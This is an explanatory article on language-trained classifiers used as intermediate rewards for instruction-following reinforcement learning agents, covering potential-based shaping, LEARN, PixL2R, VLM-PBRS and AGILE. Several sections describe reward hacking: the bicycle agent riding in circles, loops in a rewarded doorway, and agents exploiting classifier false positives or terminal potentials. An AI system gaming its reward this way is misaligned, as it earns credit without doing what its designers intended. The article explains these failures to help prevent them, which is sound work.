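# Language-trained classifiers as intermediate rewards for agents that follow instructions

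## Why agents that follow instructions need intermediate rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers use this method to train agents to follow written instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in a simulated room or "climb down the ladder" in a video game. The easiest reward to define for such an agent is given once, when the task is complete. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and in many tasks random behaviour never leads to completion, so the agent receives no reward to learn from.

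One remedy is to train a second model that takes the instruction and what the agent has done as input and outputs the probability that the two match. This probability can serve as a reward long before the task is complete. However, the agent then trains for hundreds of thousands of steps or more on a reward that is only an estimate.

### States, actions and instructions

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. At time t the agent is in state s_t and takes action a_t. The environment then moves to state s_{t+1} and pays a reward r_t. What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return:

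r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at time 3 counts as 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start, so the agent gets a higher return by finishing sooner. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until the task ends or time runs out. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

Following instructions requires only a small addition to the decision process. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) includes a language command in the definition of the process, alongside the states and actions. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) writes the policy as a function of both the state and the instruction. An instruction-conditioned policy like this takes the current observation and a written instruction and outputs an action.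 In the same room, the agent needs to move differently depending on whether the instruction mentions the ball or the key.

The reward must also depend on the instruction. The ground-truth reward correctly records whether the agent carried out the instruction, and the environment's code usually computes it. If it is zero except when the agent completes the whole task, it is a sparse reward.

### A reward that almost never comes

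*Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) illustrates how unlikely an agent is to complete a task by chance. Its agent sees an image of a simulated board with up to 20 marked blocks and reads an instruction, such as to move the Toyota block to the right of the SRI block. At each step it can push one block a short way in one of four directions or stop, which gives it 81 possible actions. An average task takes 15.4 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for stopping when the blocks are in the goal arrangement and −1 for stopping anywhere else or attempting a blocked move. It receives a small penalty for every other step.

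An agent that picks actions uniformly at random has a 1 in 81^15 chance, or about 2 in 10^29, of producing a particular sequence of 15 actions. Many different sequences reach the goal, so its chance of success is higher, but still too low for any training run to be long enough on a task of average length. Measurements by Misra and colleagues agree. They scored each attempt by how far the blocks ended up from their goal positions, in block widths. An agent that stopped immediately scored 5.95 on average. One that acted at random scored 15.3, because it mostly scattered blocks that should have stayed put. Its closest approach to the goal during an episode averaged 5.92, so it hardly ever got nearer than where it began.

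Nearly all the rewards an agent in this position receives are penalties. Misra and colleagues observed that this led the policy to settle quickly on always choosing the same poor actions and to stop exploring. They added a term to the training objective that favours more random behaviour, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Mirchandani and colleagues point to another difficulty besides length. Some tasks have bottlenecks, which are states the agent must pass through but gets no reward for reaching. In one of their grid worlds, the agent must pick up a key of the right colour before it can open a locked door. Picking up the key earns no reward, so doing it once by luck does not itself make the agent more likely to do it again.

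### Writing the missing rewards by hand

The obvious answer is to pay the agent for getting part of the way. An extra reward of this kind, added to the ground-truth reward to guide learning before the task is complete, is a shaping reward. Misra and colleagues used two. One paid the agent whenever the blocks moved closer to the goal arrangement and charged it whenever they moved away. The other favoured the actions in a recorded demonstration, because the direct path to the goal is sometimes blocked and the agent must first move away from it. With both terms the mean error fell to 3.60 block widths, against 4.65 for an agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations. Without the closeness term it was 4.33. (These figures are each the best of three runs.)

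So rewarding closeness to the goal was useful, but it required knowing the goal in advance. Each of the 11,871 training instructions came with a recorded goal arrangement, and the training environment gave the reward code access to the exact position of every block. At test time the agent needed only the picture and the text. Training on a new instruction, however, requires supplying its goal state first, which Mirchandani and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

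If a program generates the instructions from a fixed grammar, the same program can check whether the agent has fulfilled them. Human-written instructions have no such checker. Misra and colleagues took theirs from a corpus by Bisk and colleagues (2016), kept only those that move a single block, and were left with a vocabulary of 1,426 words. Their reward code compared the blocks with the recorded goal arrangement, so it never had to interpret the sentences. "Make a cup of coffee", an example from Mirchandani and colleagues, has no single goal position from which to measure a distance, and a robot with a camera has no list of exact coordinates.

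Experts do not reliably get handwritten rewards right, even for a single task. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of them. Writing a separate function for each of several thousand instructions is unlikely to go better.

### Classifiers that read the instruction

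A language-grounded classifier takes an instruction and a state, video or trajectory (the record of states and actions in an episode) and outputs the probability that they match. It learns from examples of matching and mismatched pairs. People or programs can often produce these pairs more easily than they can write reward code, since recognising that a ball is next to a key takes less skill than defining "next to" for every room and camera angle. If the classifier generalises, it can also score instructions for which nobody wrote a reward.

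Researchers have used the classifier's output in three ways. The most cautious is to add it to the ground-truth reward as a shaping reward, so the environment still determines whether the agent succeeded.

The classifier can also replace the ground-truth reward entirely. Goyal and colleagues describe a system by Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) that does this, training the classifier alongside the policy. This approach is attractive when no code can check success, but it leaves nothing to correct the classifier when it is wrong.

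The remaining use of the model changes the instruction without changing the reward. If an agent told to fetch a blue box walks to a red ball instead, it has failed that instruction, but the same episode would count as a success for "go to the red ball". Hindsight relabelling stores the episode under the instruction it fulfilled, which the model either finds or confirms.

All three uses are affected by the classifier's mistakes, which are of two kinds. A false positive reward is given for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. For example, the agent puts the red ball beside a green box, and the classifier scores it as beside the green key. A false negative reward is withheld from behaviour that does fulfil the instruction, perhaps because the ball hides the key from the camera. The effect of an error depends on how the classifier is used. If the classifier is the only reward, a false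 positive makes the wrong behaviour count as success, which gives the agent an incentive to repeat it. In relabelling, a false positive puts a wrongly described episode into the training data. When the classifier's output is added to a ground-truth reward, the harm depends on how it is added, and much can go wrong even with a perfect classifier.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

For example, an agent might be told to "go to the red ball" when the ball is in the next room, through a doorway. Reaching the ball earns a ground-truth reward of 1 and ends the episode. To help the agent, a designer adds a bonus of 0.2 each time it enters the doorway. The discount factor is 0.9.

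Suppose the agent can enter the doorway straight away and can reach the ball at time 3. The goal reward is then worth 0.729. Now consider an agent that steps into the doorway, steps out, steps in again, and never goes any further. It collects the bonus at times 0, 2, 4 and so on forever, which is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.05.

Hovering in the doorway earns more reward than fetching the ball, even if the agent picks up one bonus on its way through, because fetching then earns only 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. The optimal policy under the new reward is therefore to ignore the instruction, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy faster. This could happen without any classifier errors, since a classifier for "go to the doorway" would be correct each time it gave the bonus.

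Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, met the same thing in practice. They wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. (Some later accounts, including the one in *ELLA*, have it circling the goal. The original passage has it circling the start, so the agent need not have come near the goal at all.)

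Specification gaming, which many of the papers call reward hacking, means earning a high computed reward without doing what the designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) attributes it to a reward function that the designer has misspecified. The bicycle example fits that account well, because the agent learned exactly what its reward favoured.

Capping the number of bonuses per episode or making the bonus smaller would stop the loop in the doorway. But both need tuning for each task, so a designer with many instructions would prefer a form of shaping that cannot create such loops, whatever values the designer picks.

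### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found one in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. Then for each move from a state s to a next state s', pay the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In the doorway example, let the doorway have a potential of 0.2 and all other states a potential of 0. Entering the doorway gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18. Leaving gives 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is discounted to −0.18 because it comes one step later. Each loop therefore adds 0.18 − 0.18 = 0, however often the agent repeats it.

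Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, uses a line of states as a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If each step towards the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward nets 2 and a step back nets −1. The agent therefore gains 1 on every round trip, and with enough round trips it can collect far more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, a step forward still nets 2, but a step back nets −4. A round trip then loses 2, as it does without shaping.

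The same cancellation works for any route. Take an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})].

Look at s_1. Arriving there contributes +γΦ(s_1), and leaving contributes −γΦ(s_1). For s_2 the two terms are +γ²Φ(s_2) and −γ²Φ(s_2). Every state between the two ends drops out in this way, and the whole sum comes to

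γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The term Φ(s_0) depends only on the starting state, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) depends on the last state. It shrinks towards zero as N grows if the process never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only the constant Φ(s_0) then remains, so a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This property is called policy invariance. Klassen gives a slightly stronger version, in which the value of any policy from a state s falls by exactly Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a kind of converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some decision process.

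Φ does not have to be accurate for this to hold. The instruction stays the same throughout an episode, so a classifier's score for each state under that instruction can serve as the potential, even if some scores are wrong. Goyal and colleagues build their shaping reward from a classifier's output in this way. Mirchandani and colleagues achieve invariance differently, by subtracting the bonuses at the end of successful episodes. If the classifier is still training, the potential changes along with its scores. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that earlier work also covers changing potentials, under fairly mild conditions.

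### The potential at the end of an episode

Real training episodes end, so γ^N Φ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. Its value depends on where the episode finished, which depends on what the agent did. Grześ shows with a small example that this can break the guarantee. From one state, the agent can move to either of two terminal states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, so the agent should choose it. With shaping, though, the first is worth 1000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ, which makes the first larger for any γ above 10/99. At γ = 0.9, the values are 900 and 109.

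Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move. This doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's choices. Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 for whatever state the episode stops in does solve it. The shaping reward on the last move then cancels any gains or losses accumulated as the potential rose or fell. The shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s_0), and the argument for policy invariance holds.

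The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. Otherwise, an agent standing in the doorway when time runs out would keep 0.2γ^N for being there. The doorway's potential is zero only for that visit. It is still 0.2 in another episode where the agent passes through and continues.

When a classifier serves as the potential, it is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, and the mistake is harmful. A classifier for the finished task gives its highest scores to states that look like completion, and episodes tend to stop in those states. If the code includes the classifier's score for the final state in the reward, a false positive there increases the agent's return, whereas setting the end potential to zero removes that gain.

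It also matters that the agent receives the change in potential rather than the potential itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two on a locomotion task. In the doorway example, an agent that received 0.2 for every step it spent there could stand still and collect 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, nearly twice what it got by stepping in and out. Misra and colleagues tested a similar scheme, replacing the task reward with a penalty at each step equal to the agent's current distance from the goal. Learning failed to converge, and the mean error was 8.36 block widths, worse than doing nothing. I would not treat this result as strong support for the theorem, because their agent maximised the immediate reward of each action, and the theorem concerns the total return.

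That number only weakly supports the theorem, though, because their agent maximised the immediate reward of each action, and the theorem concerns the total return.

### How fast the agent learns

Policy invariance means that adding a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. It doesn't determine how many episodes the agent needs to find one. Designers care most about that number, because they added the reward to speed up learning.

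The potential that speeds up learning most is the optimal value function V*, which gives the expected return from each state under an optimal policy. Klassen points out that with Φ = V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem becomes zero, which makes learning easy. An action's average shaped reward is then its original reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse action, so the agent can tell a good move from a bad one without waiting to see how the episode turns out.

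Nobody knows V* in advance, so Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates of it. In one of their test problems, the agent crosses a grid from corner to corner and gets a reward of -1 for each step. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the random moves. In another problem, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag. A classifier that detects finished subtasks could supply a similar potential, but in this problem the designers knew the subtasks and their order beforehand.

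A bad potential can waste a lot of training time. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score to a cupboard that leads nowhere, the agent gets a reward as soon as it steps in and the matching penalty only when it steps out. It has to learn about both before the cupboard stops looking attractive. Until its first success on a sparse-reward task, the shaping reward is also the only positive reward it receives. Fetching the ball is still the optimal policy under the theorem, but the training budget may run out while the agent is exploring cupboards.

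Potential-based shaping also depends on having a ground-truth reward. Without one, the sum reduces to exactly −Φ(s_0) for every episode with an end potential of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Shaping can therefore make a classifier safe as a supplement to a ground-truth reward, but not as a substitute for one. A system that uses the classifier as its only reward has to reward the agent for the verdicts themselves, including false positives.

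## Rewarding actions that match the instruction (LEARN, 2019)

Goyal and colleagues built LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), an early system that turns ordinary sentences into a shaping reward. LEARN is a classifier that compares a sentence with the actions the agent has taken so far. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player guides an explorer through rooms full of ladders, ropes, doors and enemies. An agent that acts at random in this game almost never earns a reward.

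### Learning from descriptions of human play

Goyal and colleagues cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recorded games by human players and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to describe them. The workers wrote 6,870 descriptions, many of them rough. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) reprints a few, including "climb up of the laddar and go the left".

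LEARN reduces each video clip to an action-frequency vector, which holds the fraction of time the player spent on each available action. If the player pressed left for 6 steps out of 10, jumped for 3 and did nothing for 1, the vector has 0.6 for left, 0.3 for jump, 0.1 for no action and 0 for everything else. The classifier takes this vector as input instead of the video, along with the sentence. One part of the network processes the vector and another encodes the sentence. Further layers combine the two and output probabilities for two classes, RELATED and UNRELATED.

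A positive example pairs a clip's action counts with its own description. For negative examples, Goyal and colleagues either swapped in a description from elsewhere in the data or kept the description and invented the action counts. Both methods are easy but can produce flawed examples. Many clips presumably show the explorer walking left, so a swapped description will sometimes be true of the new clip, and the network then learns from a wrong label. Invented counts may look unlike human play, in which case the network can reject them without using the description.

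### From probabilities to rewards

During reinforcement learning, LEARN uses the classifier's output as a potential:

φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t).

Here f_t is the action-frequency vector at time t, and p_R and p_U are the probabilities of RELATED and UNRELATED. They add up to 1, so φ lies between −1 and 1. On top of the ground-truth reward, the agent receives

γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1}).

Suppose the instruction is "go left", γ is 0.99, and one more press of the left button raises p_R from 0.7 to 0.8. Then p_U falls from 0.3 to 0.2, φ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the reward is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194. If the next action leaves the probabilities unchanged, the reward is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006, a small penalty for making no progress. When the match is poor and φ is negative, an action that changes nothing gets a small positive reward instead, such as 0.006 at φ = −0.6.

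These small rewards depend on where the potential is zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding the same constant to every state's potential can change how much the shaping helps, even though the states' ranking stays the same.

Using fractions of the whole episode also limits how much later actions can affect the reward. The eleventh action can change a fraction by at most 1/11, but the two-hundredth can change it by at most 1/200. Unless the classifier is very sensitive to small differences, most of the shaping reward arrives early, and little is left to guide the agent through the last room.

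### Results on 15 tasks

Goyal and colleagues designed 15 tasks, each with a fixed starting point and a fixed goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each task had three descriptions, and the researchers trained 10 agents per description for 500,000 steps, for a total of 450 runs with the language reward.

On average, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes successfully, compared with 903 for agents with only the ground-truth reward. The paper reports this as a 60 per cent gain, but 1,529 is 69 per cent more than 903.

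The average depends heavily on task 4, which is easy. According to Cao and colleagues' readings, agents completed it almost 12,000 times with LEARN and about 6,000 times without. Spread over 15 tasks, that difference accounts for about 400 of the average's total gain of 626. On the harder task 6, agents succeeded only about 90 times even with LEARN.

The results for individual tasks are therefore more informative. Goyal and colleagues measured learning speed by the area under the curve of successes against training steps. LEARN did significantly better on 11 of the 15 tasks and significantly worse on one. They also ran each finished policy for another 10,000 steps without further training, and LEARN was better on 8 tasks. The language reward usually helped, but less uniformly than one would expect from the headline figure. The other agents in the comparison also had no extra help with exploration,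 and Huang and colleagues later found that rewards of this kind perform worse than exploration bonuses.

### What action counts leave out

Action counts don't record the order of actions. "Go left, then climb the ladder" and "climb the ladder, then go left" describe different routes, but an agent that follows either one can end up with the same counts. The counts also leave out objects. Cao and colleagues give "Go towards the key" and "Avoid the pit" as instructions that make no sense without the picture, since the right direction depends on where the key or the pit is.

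The counts also record only the agent's actions, not their effects. An agent that pushes left against a wall for a whole episode has a perfect action-frequency vector for "go left", so the classifier would give it a high score, which is a false positive.

Cao and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing the counts with video. Their model takes 15 evenly spaced frames from each 150-frame clip and passes them through a pretrained image encoder. BERT, a pretrained language model, encodes the sentence. Two more networks process the frames and the words as sequences. The model then averages each sequence into a single vector and compares the two vectors to estimate whether the sentence matches the clip. For negative examples, Cao and colleagues used descriptions of other parts of the same recorded game.

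They report about 1,760 successful episodes on the 15 tasks, against about 1,500 for LEARN. But their classifier matched clips to descriptions with only 67 per cent accuracy, and they put LEARN's accuracy at around 82 per cent. The two accuracies are not really comparable, because the models had different negative examples. A less accurate classifier can also give a more useful reward, since accuracy on recorded clips does not measure how well the scores guide an agent during play.

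I would not conclude much from the difference in successes either. Cao and colleagues report no significance test, and they took LEARN's published results as their baseline. Task 4 again has a large effect, since its rise from almost 12,000 successes to 14,000 accounts for about half of the average gain.

### From action counts to pixels

A robot arm moves continuously, so there is no fixed list of actions to count. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) therefore trained a classifier directly on camera images. They used 13 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm presses buttons, turns taps and opens windows. For each task, they generated 100 scenes with objects in random places.

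They then used Meta-World's handwritten rewards to train a separate policy in each scene, which produced a video of the robot succeeding. Human demonstrations would also have worked. Crowd workers wrote 520 descriptions. Most mentioned only the object the robot handled, so a description from one scene could be used for any other scene of the same task.

Goyal and colleagues chose negative examples more carefully than in LEARN. Where a scene had several objects, they paired the video with the description of a task for one of the other objects in view. If they had used random descriptions, most would have mentioned an object that was not in the scene, and the network could have learned to check only whether the object was present and ignore what the robot did with it.

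PixL2R has to score episodes that are still in progress, so its training data included partial videos. The beginning of a video is hard to classify because an arm that has just started to move could be heading for any object. Goyal and colleagues found that training on such examples with RELATED and UNRELATED labels made the network worse at judging complete videos.

PixL2R replaces the labels with a graded target, s × l/L, where L is the length of the full video, l is the length of the part shown, and s is 1 for a matching description and −1 for a mismatch. A quarter of the way through the video, the target is 0.25 or −0.25, so a wrong guess produces only a small error. At the end, the target is 1 or −1. For matching descriptions, the target is in effect a progress reward, and PixL2R uses the predicted score as its potential.

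Goyal and colleagues tested PixL2R on new scenes and new descriptions of the same 13 tasks. They kept the 16 of 39 test scenes in which agents learned significantly better from the handwritten reward than from the sparse reward. The others were presumably too easy or too hard to show a difference. On these 16, PixL2R significantly improved on both the sparse reward (p = 0.007) and the handwritten reward (p = 0.034).

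Selecting scenes where the sparse reward did badly tends to pick out some where it was merely unlucky. If the same runs served as the baseline, they somewhat exaggerate the improvement over the sparse reward. The comparison with the handwritten reward is biased in the opposite direction, which makes that result more convincing.

They also removed parts of the model one at a time, each time adding its output to the handwritten reward:

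| Reward | Mean successful episodes | p-value against handwritten reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| With PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| With PixL2R, last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| With PixL2R, word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| With PixL2R, frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| With PixL2R, one camera instead of three | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| With PixL2R, RELATED/UNRELATED labels | 102.0 | 0.64 |

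Ignoring word order did no harm, probably because the descriptions were so simple that "green" and "button" were enough to identify the task. Ignoring frame order removed the whole benefit. This may be because averaging all the frames hides where the robot is now, which the last frame shows directly. The paper's explanation, that an unordered set of frames does not show which way the robot is moving, is less likely because a single frame does not show that either, and the version with only the last frame did well.

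### Harder descriptions

The original PixL2R scenes never contained two objects of the same kind, so the network might have learned only to detect objects. In a thesis from the same university, *Evaluating the Robustness of Natural Language Reward Shaping Models to Spatial Relations*, Yun (2020) tested this with scenes that had two copies of the target object. The descriptions had to specify which copy was the target, as in "push the button near the door".

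Yun compared three versions of PixL2R, trained on the original data, the original data plus the new scenes, and the original data without descriptions containing "left" or "right". Agents trained with any of them did about as well as agents with the handwritten reward, and far better than agents with only the sparse reward. The version without "left" and "right" did best of the three, and the version with the extra data did worst.

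This result seems to favor PixL2R, but Yun suspected that the test was too easy. The procedure for making scenes discarded any in which an agent with the handwritten reward failed to learn, which may have removed the crowded ones. Many of the workers also wrote simple descriptions, such as "push the left button".

A more basic problem with the test is that the agents still received the sparse reward. A classifier that could not tell the two buttons apart would still draw the arm towards buttons in general, and with only two to try, the agent would soon learn from the sparse reward which was correct. This would also explain why removing "left" and "right" did not hurt performance. Measuring how often the classifier favours the correct button would have tested its understanding of the descriptions more directly.

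### Whether the optimal policy really stays the same

LEARN and PixL2R both use potential-based shaping, which should leave the optimal policies unchanged. However, the usual theorem covers potentials that depend on the current state, while LEARN's potential depends on every action since the episode began and PixL2R's depends on the sequence of images so far.

This matters little, because the history can count as part of the state, and the intermediate terms then cancel as before. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this argument for potentials that depend on the history of states, and the same reasoning works for past actions. For an episode of N steps, LEARN's shaping rewards again add up to γ^N φ(f_N) − φ(f_0), and φ(f_0) is the same for every policy. If a potential also depends on the action the agent is about to take, the first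 term depends on the agent's first choice, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that such potentials need an extra correction. In practice, though, if the agent's network receives only the screen as input, it cannot predict a reward that depends on earlier actions, so the shaping reward will appear partly random.

The last term, γ^N φ(f_N), causes a more serious problem. Suppose the instruction is to go left to a key, and falling into a pit ends the episode. One agent walks left for 10 steps and falls in, with φ = 0.9 at the end. Its final term is worth 0.99^10 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81. Another agent takes a careful route and reaches the key after 100 steps, also with φ = 0.9. Its goal reward and final term together are worth about 0.70. If the shaping reward has full weight, the agent earns more by falling into the pit than by reaching the key.

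Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, which solves this. The two agents then earn 0 and 0.37, apart from the constant φ(f_0). The PixL2R paper cites Grześ's result to support its guarantee, but its reward formula has no special rule for the last step. If the code follows the formula, the guarantee does not hold.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a learned potential, the designer has to impose this condition explicitly. Some researchers deliberately leave it out. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end for a stronger effect on learning speed, even though this may change the optimal policy.

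### Potentials from pretrained models

LEARN and PixL2R both needed thousands of labelled pairs from the agent's own environment. More recent systems get their scores from pretrained models instead. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model (VLM), a model pretrained on images paired with text. Their method, VLM-PBRS, gives the VLM two images from the agent's experience and a description of the goal, and prompts it to choose the image closer to the goal. A smaller network is then trained to give higher scores to the chosen images, and its output serves as the potential.

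Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the end of each episode and limit it to 0.9 elsewhere. The goal reward is 1, so when an episode ends at the goal, the reward for the last step is 1 minus the previous potential, or at least 0.1. If the previous potential were above 1, the agent would receive an immediate penalty for reaching the goal. The optimal policy would be the same in theory, but the agent would take longer to find it.

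The VLM-PBRS paper compared its method, which uses a learned score as a potential, with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns from the same kind of preferences but uses the score directly as a reward. Both methods also received the sparse reward. Each was run five times on simulated robot arm tasks in Meta-World and in a kitchen. Both helped with opening a window and a microwave. On three other tasks (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch), RL-VLM-F interfered with learning, while VLM-PBRS still did better than the sparse reward alone. LEARN did not compare similar scores used as a potential and as a plain reward, and these results favour the potential.

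The VLMs' preferences were correct only 48 to 75 per cent of the time across seven tasks, while always choosing the same image position would score 49.5 per cent. In Meta-World, the VLM chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, regardless of which image came second. On the two tasks where the VLM's accuracy was no better than chance, VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the sparse reward.

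Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each setting on a door-opening task. More accurate answers led to faster learning. Agents given mostly wrong answers tended to do worse than the sparse baseline at first but eventually overtook it, even when every answer was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping reward may make the agent explore more. If so, some of the benefit of VLM-PBRS does not depend on whether the VLM's answers are right, and a fair test of a language-based potential should compare it with one whose scores are random or reversed.

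*LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses a pretrained language model more narrowly, to choose the weights of several handwritten components, such as approaching a target or collecting it. The weighted sum is the potential for a team of agents in a foraging game. This limits the errors the language model can make, but someone has to write the components first.

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies potentials to agents that are language models. The agents act in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and ScienceWorld, which sets simple science tasks. For each task, Zhao and colleagues list milestones based on the task description and one successful attempt by an expert. A pretrained model, with no further training, then estimates the furthest milestone the agent has reached. Each milestone has a value between 0 and 1, and the potential is the value of that furthest milestone.

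The baseline was GRPO, a training method that samples several attempts at the same task and favours those that did better than the group's average. When the only reward is for success or failure, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Adding the potential raised success rates in all six combinations of agent and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain was from 66.4 to 74.7 per cent.

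However, this is not policy-invariant shaping, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They discount future rewards by an extra factor ρ, which stops the intermediate potentials from cancelling. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the potential terms in the return from time t are

−Φ(x_t) + 0.5 Φ(x_{t+1}) + 0.25 Φ(x_{t+2}) + …,

where x_t is everything the agent has seen and done up to time t. An action that leads to a wrongly high score can therefore look better than it is. Setting ρ = 1 would restore the cancellation, but their formula would still include the potential at the end of the episode.

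The main comparison also does not show how much of the improvement comes from the potentials themselves, because the method gives separate credit to each action while the baseline gives one score to the whole attempt. Testing a version with ρ = 1 and an end potential of zero would show how much of the improvement remains when the guarantee holds.

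## Learning to recognise the goal state (AGILE, 2018)

LEARN and the later potential-based systems all keep a ground-truth reward, so someone still has to write code that recognises success. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement. Its method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains a classifier on examples of finished tasks and rewards the agent using only the classifier's output.

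One example instruction in AGILE is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any direction, and the positions of any blue blocks don't matter. Collecting pictures of finished Ls is much easier than writing code to recognise every valid arrangement.

### Two models trained together

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a five-by-five grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent sees an image of the whole grid. It moves one cell at a time and can pick up, carry and drop blocks.

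The classifier D takes an instruction c and a single state s, and outputs the probability that s is a goal state for c. Its positive examples come from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with goal states, which show the finished arrangement but not how to build it. Its negative examples are states that the agent has recently visited, paired with the instruction it was following. Training the classifier minimises

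L = −E_examples[log D(c, s)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(c, s))],

where each E is an average over one of the two sources. The first term penalises low scores for the examples, and the second penalises high scores for the agent's states.

Meanwhile the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

r̂_1 + γ r̂_2 + γ² r̂_3 + …, where r̂_t = 1 if D(c, s_t) > 0.5 and 0 otherwise,

plus a small term that favours random behaviour.

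The agent earns this reward on every step it spends in an accepted state. An episode lasts 30 steps, so an agent that reaches the goal at step 10 and stays there collects 21 rewards. But if the classifier wrongly accepts a state that the agent can reach at step 4, stopping there earns 27, so the agent gains nothing by going on to the goal.

Training the two models together should correct such errors. If the agent stays in a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state appears often among the negative examples, and the classifier learns to reject it. Bahdanau and colleagues took this idea from GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning; Ho and Ermon, 2016), in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. AGILE adds the instruction to the classifier's input and otherwise uses only states, so the examples don't need to include actions.

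### When successes become negative examples

But once the agent starts to follow instructions correctly, its successes also enter the training data as negatives. Suppose the classifier gives a correct arrangement a score of 0.9. The penalty is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, if the arrangement comes from the examples, but −log 0.1, or about 2.3, if the agent built it, in which case training pushes the score down.

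The score it should settle at follows from the loss. For a given instruction, let p_data(s) be how often state s appears among the examples and p_agent(s) how often it appears among the agent's states. The state contributes

−p_data(s) log D − p_agent(s) log(1 − D)

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_data(s)/D = p_agent(s)/(1 − D), so the ideal classifier outputs

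D(c, s) = p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_agent(s)).

An untrained agent almost never reaches a goal state, so p_agent is close to 0 there and D is close to 1. If the agent eventually visits goal states as often as they appear in the examples, D falls to 0.5. The agent is rewarded only when D is above 0.5, so a perfect agent receives no reward.

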